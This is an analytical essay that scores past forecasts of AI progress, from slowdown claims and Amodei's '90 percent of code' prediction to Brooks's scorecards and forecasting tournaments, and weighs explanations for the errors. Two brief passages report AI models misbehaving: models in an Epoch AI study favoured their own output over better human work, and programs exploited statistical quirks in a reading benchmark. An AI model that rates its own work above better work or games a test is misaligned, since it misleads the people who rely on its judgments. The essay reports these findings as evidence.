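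The reports about individual models were largely right. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and announced less than two months later that it would withdraw the model from its service for software developers. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. The broader claim that pre-training had stopped producing gains is less certain, because a year later Google's Oriol Vinyals credited better pre-training for part of a large improvement in the company's Gemini 3 model.

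The broad claim that AI progress was slowing proved wrong within weeks. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which the company's GPT-4o had scored about 5%.

### GPT-5 and the New Yorker

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, disappointing many people who had hoped for another leap. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, then published an essay in the New Yorker and summarized it on his own site. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he argued that bigger pre-training runs had brought smaller and smaller gains since GPT-4, so companies had turned to post-training. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected post-training to produce "incrementally better products" but no more large leaps.

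Newport put his boldest claim as a question, asking whether current AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". He didn't say how long "a while" was, so there is no set date for judging the forecast. He was firmer in a radio interview, WGLT's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), where he said that making models bigger had "stopped working across the board" and that tools meant to do office work on their own weren't reliable enough. He thought people worried about mass automation could relax about roughly the next five years, because the technology wasn't capable of it and had no route to becoming capable soon.

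The weakest point of Newport's essay turned out to be its forecast for language models. He correctly observed that companies had shifted toward post-training, but he wrongly assumed that it could only refine abilities the models already had. A reader of his site also objected that he had confused AI with language models, which are only one kind of AI, and this was a fair criticism of the essay's title.

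### What the models did next

| Test | Earlier best score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 8%, early 2025 | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles with an unstated rule) | 3%, OpenAI's o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index (paid freelance projects) | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort |

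The early scores come from the papers that introduced the tests: *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025), *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025). Anthropic (November 2026) gives both scores for its Claude model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes the score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

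Changes in testing alone can't explain gains this large, but the conditions did differ. The models that scored 8% or less on Humanity's Last Exam had no tools, while Claude Fable 5.2 did. The exam's makers had also favored questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the very low first scores. On the Remote Labor Index, "high effort" means the model used more computing power on each project. The setup can greatly affect scores. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

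Mathematics gave stronger evidence, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, July 2026) discusses an example, found with Claude Fable, that refuted a long-standing conjecture in algebra. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof for half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, showing that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). A proof of the Riemann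 hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

Office work has changed less than these results suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model met the group's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

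Epoch AI's result is compatible with the score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where each project has a client's brief and judges ask whether a client would accept the finished file. An employee also has to decide which question is worth answering. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one of Epoch AI's tasks, the analysis of a data center. Epoch AI's tasks all come from one small organization, so they are weak evidence of how models would do in other workplaces, such as an insurance office.

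| Claim | What it covered | Verdict by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning may be reaching scaling limits | Larger models on specific abilities | Too early by at least one generation |
| Marcus, as he later explained it: scaling won't lead to AGI | Human-level AI | Open |
| The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters, 2024: disappointing returns | Pre-training and particular models | Largely true |
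| The Decoder, 2024: a ceiling | All language models | False |
| Newport, 2025: no more large leaps for a while | Language models | False for mathematics and puzzles, less clearly false for office work |
| Newport, 2025: no mass automation in about five years | Jobs | Open until 2030 |

### Ninety percent of the code

Optimists also had trouble predicting dates. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), recorded on March 10, Amodei said that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was probably three to six months away, and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI wrote essentially all of it. He didn't specify whose code he meant, but he said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure.

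The press made Amodei's forecast broader and more certain. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and the caption under his photograph changed "may" to "will". Entrepreneur reported that AI would write "every line of code within the next year". Both articles also quoted his twelve-month forecast directly, so a careful reader could have noticed the difference.

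Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assessed Amodei's forecast about seven months after he made it. It charitably applied the forecast only to Anthropic, since the forecast would have looked much worse for programming in general. The best test was AI's share of merged code, which is code that programmers have accepted into a shared codebase. A few teams had reached about 90%, but the paper put the company's average closer to 50% and judged the forecast false.

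| Date | Months after the forecast | Source | AI's share of code at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | 7 | Redwood Research's estimate | About 50% of merged lines |
| January 2026 | 10 | Boris Cherny, Anthropic engineer | "Pretty much 100%" |
| September 2026 | 18 | Securities filing | Over 90% of contributions |

In October 2025, Amodei called his forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to "many teams" and not uniformly. Cherny's figure, which Fortune (2026) took from a social media post, is also an informal remark, and Cherny created the company's coding product. The filing is better evidence because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports the figure from the amended filing in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The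 headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) presents the figure as the share of Claude's own code, but it covers the company's codebase.

The forecast therefore had the right direction but the wrong date. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a six-month forecast has a margin of just under two months, so it would have counted as correct if Anthropic had reached 90% by early November 2025. The company was probably well short of that in October. The filing doesn't show when it passed 90%, but it did so no more than twelve months after the latest date Amodei gave. Redwood Research took his words to mean about a 65% chance of this happening within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%.

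The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. A programmer who writes 100 lines and has AI write 900 reaches 90%, whether the 900 lines replace a week's work or produce an unnecessary chart. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

A second figure in the filing shows how hard these measures are to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If they still wrote 10% of it by hand, they were writing more than 4.5 times their total daily output in 2024. If they wrote no more by hand than that 2024 total, their share was at most about 2%. So either Claude's share was far above 90%, or the two figures count different things.

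Amodei's larger forecasts aren't due yet. At the same event in 2025, he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two to four years, or between 2027 and 2029. He later told the podcaster Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast several years ahead, but too wide to be useful for one of three to six months.

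### Brooks on the end of deep learning

In 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) marked this prediction as correct. His main evidence was an article in The Economist headlined "An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in".

That was generous scoring, because a technology can have limits without being over, and Brooks admitted that hype was still the main theme of the coverage. A year earlier he had thought that only "opinion pieces by non-reporters" were going that far. Predictions about the press also need separate scores from predictions about machines, since Brooks's forecast would have been right if newspapers had wrongly announced the end of deep learning in 2020.

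In the same scorecard, Brooks compared GPT-3 to a Ouija board and wrote that its rants would "not let it be part of any serious product". Less than six months later, GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3.

Another 2018 forecast has brought Brooks more credit. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported that it had arrived in 2023 with large language models. Brooks agrees, and points out that the key paper on their design had come out in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be. At the start of 2023, with ChatGPT already public, he still thought it might be the kind of hybrid favored by Marcus, with whom he had founded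 a robotics company. A more basic problem with the forecast is that language models are deep learning, so Brooks was right that something big would come but, on a strict reading, wrong that it would be beyond deep learning.

Brooks's forecasts about language models have been less accurate. In January 2023, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, he wrote that they might "find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off as people struggled to build real systems with them. He gave no date, but a tool that writes most of a large company's code has more than a niche use.

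He may have judged one of his forecasts too harshly. He predicted that a conversational agent able to keep track of long-term context would be in use by 2025, and he now calls this too optimistic because chatbots have no lasting memory beyond the current conversation. But by 2025, ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations. It did this by using stored text rather than updating the model itself, so whether the forecast was correct depends on what counts as memory.

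His latest forecast about language models covers 2026 to 2035. He expects models that can explain which data led to which outputs to be "key" to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. This forecast will be hard to score because people will disagree about which deployments fit that description.

### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys and forecasting tournaments are easier to score than articles because the organizers ask for dates or probabilities. In 2016, researchers asked machine learning specialists when AI would reach a series of milestones, such as particular games and writing tasks. Patrick Levermore checked the answers in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. Shifting all the forecasts earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made them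 less accurate. But the Brier score for the median forecasts was 0.21, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Levermore had to judge for himself whether some milestones had happened.

Forecasts made just before the boom did worse. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organized a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the actual figure was 50.3%. But image recognition that could withstand deliberate tampering improved more slowly than they expected.

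The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with 80 experts on various subjects and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier contests. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), it compared their forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts on AI | Probability from superforecasters |
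|---|---|---|
| The actual 2025 score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual 2025 score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual 2025 score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the progress, as Go specialists had before AlphaGo, and the people with the best general forecasting records underestimated it more. One surge in language models produced all four results, so the table is weaker evidence about the forecasters' skill than four independent misses would be. Across all the tournament's short-range questions, including those on other subjects, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

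The slowdown articles can't be scored the same way because they gave no probabilities. But readers who took the broad claims of a slowdown at face value would have made the same mistake as the tournament's forecasters, and with less excuse, since they could already try o1 by November 2024. Researchers had meanwhile come to expect faster progress. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a late-2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

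## Why forecasts and results diverged

In six of the eight cases, the best-known forecasts were mostly too early or too high. Some forecasts about chess and Go were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and writers who reported a slowdown in language models underestimated later progress.

| Case | Main voice | Horizon | Direction and size of error | What forecasters misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
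| Shakey, 1970 | Researcher quoted in a magazine (disputed) | 3–8 years | At least 48 years too early | Capability |
| Robots of the 1980s | Analysts and a consultant | 6–7 years | Too high: about 1.4–2.7 times for factories, 300 times for homes | Deployment, and for homes also capability |
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Government planners | 10–20 years | More than 20 years too early for conversation | Both |
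| Chess and Go | Researchers and players | 2–100 years | Chess up to 30 years too early, Go 8 to more than 80 years too late | Capability |
| Self-driving cars, 2010s | Company executives | 1–7 years | Too early, and most still unfulfilled in 2026 | Deployment, and for private cars also capability |
| Watson and radiology | A company, doctors and a researcher | 1–10 years | Watson never became the promised adviser; radiology forecast about right on images, wrong on jobs | Capability for Watson, deployment for radiology |
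| Household robots since 2000 | Companies and trade bodies | 1–20 years | Mostly too early, though one forecast of humanoid sales was too low | Both |
| Language-model slowdown, 2022–2025 | Critics and reporters | Mostly none stated | Too pessimistic, overtaken within weeks to about a year | Capability |

These cases are all famous, so they can't show how often forecasts fail, but they can help test explanations for the errors. A proposed cause should have been stronger where the forecasts were worse, and it should explain why they were too early or too late. For example, slow buyers might explain why driverless taxis spread later than companies promised, but they can't explain errors in forecasts of when a computer would beat a top Go player, because AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol didn't depend on sales.

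Whether a forecast was too optimistic or too pessimistic depended partly on where the machine had to work. Most forecasts for machines that had to handle objects or fit into a workplace were too optimistic, while the largest underestimates were for tasks that a program can do entirely inside a computer. Exceptions include computer conversation, which came decades later than Japan's planners expected, and a door-to-door driverless taxi service in San Francisco, which came about eight years earlier than Rodney Brooks expected.

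In nearly all the cases, journalists got the dates from someone else, so their choice of whom to quote is an obvious possible cause of the gap between forecasts and results.

### Who gets quoted

In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims. The institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and that one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. It also reports that 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities and six times the share from government.

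The institute's pages define that 33% in two ways. The 2018 announcement describes it as the share of articles based on industry sources, but Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes it as the share of unique sources who come from industry. The two can differ widely. If ten articles all quote the same chief executive and each also quotes a different professor, every article has an industry source, but only one of the eleven people quoted comes from industry.

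A newer count, in Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found a higher share, with 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times articles it examined from January to March 2024 working in commercial technology. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and some of those people were presumably discussing lawsuits or business deals rather than making predictions. She also noted that the newspaper called company staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

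The academics who appear in AI coverage are often the same few people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a 2019 study of thirty years of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. The same forecast in five newspapers may therefore come from one person.

Some evidence suggests that an article's sources affect how optimistic it is. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles from three leading American newspapers and found a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical than the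 staff of leading AI companies about explosive growth in AI's abilities. A reporter who calls only the companies will probably hear predictions of faster progress, but a sample of 25 is too small to estimate how much faster.

Reliance on industry sources explains the failed self-driving forecasts well, since most of the dates came from executives. It explains the early cases less well, because Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were academics and both published forecasts that were decades too early. The robot industry's trade association also came closer to the number of factory robots in 1990 than Breskin's press forecast did, so more industry sources might have improved that coverage.

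Researchers also disagree about whether news coverage has hyped AI. Nielsen cites a review of thirty studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. The researchers dispute the charge of systematic hype. They found that journalists presented AI's impact as inevitable but its course as uncertain, a forecast that nobody can score for accuracy.

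Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 AI articles from four regions, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles were the most likely to urge caution. The researchers estimate that about 33% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. However, 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative, so the region's AI coverage was less negative than the rest of its news. These results describe the tone of the articles and do not measure their accuracy.

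### Press releases

Exaggeration may also begin in press releases, and the best evidence for this comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article by giving more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying research on animals or cells to people.

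In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Study | Share of releases | Share of news after an exaggerated release | Share of news after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2014 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
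| Advice | 2019 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2019 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| People from animals or cells | 2014 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| People from animals or cells | 2019 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

In 2014 Sumner and colleagues reported that the odds of an exaggerated causal claim in the news were 20 times higher when the press release contained one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. News stories exaggerated 81% of the time when the release did (odds of about 4.3) and 18% of the time when it didn't (odds of about 0.22), so they were only 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate.

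Journalists were partly to blame. In the 2014 study, 92 stories followed press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 169 followed releases without them. At the rates in the table, about 75 stories in the first group and 30 in the second were exaggerated. So in roughly three in ten exaggerated stories, the claims went beyond the journal article even though the press release's did not.

The link held up in 2019 for causal claims and animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study linked chocolate to better health and a journalist sensibly added a warning not to eat too much, the definition counted the warning as exaggerated.

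Neither study found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage, although Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which they were 1.5 times as likely to be covered. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 releases from leading journals to the university releases and found no sign that caveats reduced coverage. News stories were also much more likely to include a caveat if the release had one.

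These studies can't show that AI press offices cause AI hype. Even in health news, the link is only an association. A scientist who oversells a result in a press release may also oversell it to a reporter over the phone, in which case a more careful release would help less than the table suggests. The studies also measured exaggeration against published papers, but there was no journal article to compare with Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis. Most AI forecasts got the date wrong, and none of the three kinds of exaggeration involves a date.

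Press releases can't fully explain the gap between AI forecasts and results, since some coverage of ASIMO promised more than Honda had. A better test would compare AI press releases with the news stories based on them to see whether the stories predicted earlier or wider use.

### Mistaking a performance for an ability

Other explanations involve mistakes in how people think about machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that mislead both researchers and the public.

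The best-known explanation is the first-step fallacy, which *Fortune* had warned about in 1982. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the Moon. IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", but Watson failed when it moved from quiz clues to cancer patients. The fallacy also fits the early hopes for Shakey and for chess programs.

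But some first steps do lead to much more capable systems. Mitchell's examples include a description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3's successors can program, pass exams and prove theorems, whether or not language models are heading toward general intelligence. One difference is that developers got from GPT-3 to GPT-4 largely by giving a similar method more data and computing power, while IBM's engineers had to find new methods for patients' records and treatment advice. A reporter could ask whether the next step needs new methods or mainly more data and computing power, though the answer is much easier to see afterward.

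The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests, and very difficult to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People overlook this because they don't notice the work their own brains do. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought could be automated then or in the near future. It is still difficult to build a robot that can feel a wet glass slipping and tighten its grip, which a person does in less than a second.

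The assumption that difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines can also make forecasts too late. Go takes people years to master, so it looked like a distant goal for machines. Moravec's observation that machines often do well at what people find hard, and badly at what people find easy, would have been a better guide to Go, but it isn't reliable either. Mitchell listed conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, and less than two years later ChatGPT was holding conversations with the public.

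The third fallacy concerns names. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell applies this criticism to benchmarks. After programs outscored people on a reading comprehension test, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs had outscored people only on that set of questions, sometimes by exploiting statistical quirks in it.

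Brooks (2017) makes a similar complaint about what Minsky called *suitcase words*, such as "learn", which cover many different abilities. A researcher may carefully claim one instance of learning, but Brooks writes that the press office and then the newspapers drop this detail when they report the result.

The fourth fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and can be separated from the body. This assumption may help explain why forecasters paid so little attention to robots' hands. Calling it a fallacy is less convincing for language models, which have learned to solve math problems without a body.

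Brooks's explanation, which applies to several of these cases, is that people see a machine's *performance* on one task and assume it has the *competence* a person would need for that task. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. This assumption works because people who can do the first usually know the rest. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but couldn't answer questions like these.

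Brooks doesn't discuss the reverse error of judging a machine's other abilities by its worst answer, which is as unreliable as judging them by its best. A person who thought that grape juice was deadly would probably be a poor adviser on anything, so GPT-3's story about the fatal drink seemed to show that the whole approach was hopeless. Brooks himself wrongly ruled GPT-3 out of any serious product.

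### Old equipment

Even a machine that works can be slow to spread, because the equipment it would replace can last for decades. Brooks argues that people who are used to software, which a company can update every hour at almost no cost, forget how long physical equipment lasts. He noted that many cars sold in 2017 would still be on the road in 2040. New factories still used a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one large manufacturer of these controllers aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

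New technology takes years to replace equipment already in use. If cars last 20 years and owners replace one in twenty each year, half the cars on the road would still need a driver in ten years, even if every new car drove itself from tomorrow. Demonstrations are of little use in predicting this delay. Brooks notes that a German team's van drove itself for 20 kilometers on a public freeway in 1987, at 90 kilometers an hour, and driverless taxis opened to the public 33 years later.

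Brooks also criticized a 2017 MarketWatch story's forecast that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He found that no robots were doing those jobs at the time and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots that could. The forecast assumed both a new capability and very fast deployment.

Brooks's argument about the slow replacement of equipment explains only part of the delay. It helps explain the errors about factory robots and taxis, but not those about Shakey, Watson or the home robots of the 1980s, which couldn't do the promised work. Some users also already own the equipment they need. Programmers could start using AI without new machinery, and at Anthropic the share of code written by AI rose from about half to over 90% within a year. Radiology software is also easy to install, but payment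 rules and radiologists' other duties have kept them at work.

### Science and falling costs

Funk offers a different explanation, which also covers the products that forecasters missed. He thinks *Technology Review*'s editors followed a "linear model", in which scientific discoveries lead to inventions, which lead to products. The editors consulted experts who were probably mostly university researchers, and universities reward scientific explanations. Many of the editors' picks, such as "glycomics" and "metabolomics", sound more like research fields than products.

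Funk argues that the large new markets came instead from steady improvements in electronic components and the internet. The number of transistors on a chip, the capacity of memory chips and the number of pixels in a camera grew by about 30% to 40% a year for decades. Smartphones became practical once fast processors, good displays and large amounts of memory were cheap enough. The magazine's four big successes and the eight products Funk says it missed all depended on such improvements.

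Sales figures give little warning, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a pocket device needs chips that cost $4,000, and people will buy it only when the chips cost $400. If chips give 35% more for the money each year, the cost falls to about $1,200 after four years, when still nobody buys the device, and reaches $400 after a little less than eight years. A forecaster who followed chip prices could have predicted that date, but one who looked only at sales would have seen nothing until then.

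This account fits chess, where ratings rose with computing power, and helps explain the underestimates of language models. It doesn't fit the home robots of the 1980s, because cheaper chips didn't give them better hands and eyes. Funk's method works only if the forecaster has identified which part limits the product.

Funk also chose his examples of missed technologies after they had succeeded, and he didn't count the many products with cheap electronics that presumably failed. He treats the idea that his model would produce better forecasts as a hypothesis for others to test.

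### Money and the researchers' own part

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, places much of the responsibility for hype on researchers, who often blame journalists for it. Thais argues that researchers test systems in controlled conditions and then describe the results as if they applied everywhere. Many researchers also report a prediction without saying how uncertain it is, which physicists or statisticians would consider incomplete. DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero described the program as operating "without human knowledge", although people who understood the games had designed it.

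Financial pressure makes exaggeration worse. Private investment in AI was 18 times as high in 2022 as in 2013, according to Thais, and many leading academics receive support from technology companies. Investors expect quick returns, so researchers fall into what the social scientist Steve Rayner called the "novelty trap", exaggerating how new and fast their work is and playing down doubts about safety and reliability. Some companies have gone beyond exaggeration, such as the Chinese company Baidu, which Thais says cheated on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark and could then advertise better results.

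The label "AI" can also be worth money. One researcher whom Samuel and colleagues interviewed said that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had called itself an AI company only because it looked good on the branding, and worried that academics were doing the same to attract funding. Some news organizations use AI hype to appear forward-thinking, according to UMass Amherst's description of a 2025 article in the journal Digital Journalism.

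Incentives are hard to test against the eight cases because they were always present. Patrick Winston said in 1982 that researchers exaggerated more when money was hard to get, while Thais blames an abundance of money. If both lead to hype, funding can't explain why some periods had more hype than others. A better test would compare what the same researchers told funders, newspapers and scientific journals. It might find differences like those in Hans Berliner's chess forecasts, which were more cautious in a journal than in a newspaper.

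Skeptics have incentives too. Gary Marcus had spent his career promoting a rival approach when he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, and Brooks sells robots that compete with humanoids. People who want to correct hype can also be wrong. Thais wrote in 2024 that language models were "perhaps of limited practical utility", a judgment that was already doubtful and soon became untenable.

### Words that change their meaning

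Some of the gap between forecasts and results comes from changes in what people call AI. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop calling something intelligent once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that AI's successes became part of other fields, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Samuel and colleagues interviewed someone who had learned as a student that AI might one day check spelling. Spelling checkers are now so ordinary that few people think of them as AI.

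The AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, makes past forecasts look less accurate than they were. A forecaster in 1970 who expected "intelligent machines" to read printed text, understand spoken commands and plan routes would have been right about all three, but a reader today might still say that intelligent machines never arrived.

Changing the standard is sometimes fair. After Deep Blue, people had good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. A change is suspicious when a critic names a test, sees a machine pass it, and only then decides that the test never mattered.

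Companies and headline writers more often lower the standard for a term than raise it. *Business Insider* lowered it when it wrote of 10 million "self-driving" cars, and Mitchell complained in 2021 of attempts to achieve "full self-driving" by redefining the term.

Both kinds of redefinition affect whether a forecast is judged correct, but not what a machine can do or when it arrives. Loose wording can still mislead people at the time, if a company means driver assistance and its customers expect a car that drives itself while they sleep in the back seat.

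### Forecasts that came too late

Brooks begins his list of errors with *Amara's law*, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to help aim bombs and nearly canceled the program several times. GPS now guides airplanes and helps keep the electrical grid synchronized, uses its designers had never considered.

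The length of a forecast doesn't reliably show whether it will be too early or too late. Amara's law describes some technologies well, and if it held for AI, short forecasts would be too early and long ones too late. The hundred-year forecast for Go and the one-year promises of robotaxis fit this pattern. But Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 was far too early, and forecasters in 2021 underestimated how well language models would do at mathematics within a year.

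Extending a trend can also make a forecast too high or too low. Brooks gives the example of the iPod. The storage that $400 bought doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, a $400 iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best model then held 128 because customers already had room for all their music. Similarly, the factory robot boom of the early 1980s stopped when car makers cut their orders. In Go, the trend before AlphaGo was nearly flat, so extending it would have given a forecast that was too low.

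Some late forecasts may have been unavoidable. Brooks writes that deep learning's success was thirty years in the making and that nobody saw it coming. The second claim is probably too strong, since the people who kept working on neural networks must have expected something from them. But if such breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, forecasters can't use a trend to predict the date of the next one.

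Sober journalism can also miss rapid change. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022. The articles were mostly cautious and covered everyday uses more than speculative futures, so they largely avoided the hype that AI coverage is usually criticized for. Yet ChatGPT appeared five months later, and their readers would have had little warning of how quickly the technology would change.

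Four of the proposed causes mainly explain forecasts that were too optimistic: reliance on company sources, exaggerated press releases, the pursuit of funding, and forgetting how long old equipment lasts. None of them explains why specialists with every reason to promote AI underestimated how well it would do at Go and mathematics. Judging a machine as if it were a person, extending the latest trend and overlooking cheaper computing can each make a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic. These three are better candidates for a general explanation, but they are also easier to fit to a case once the result is known.
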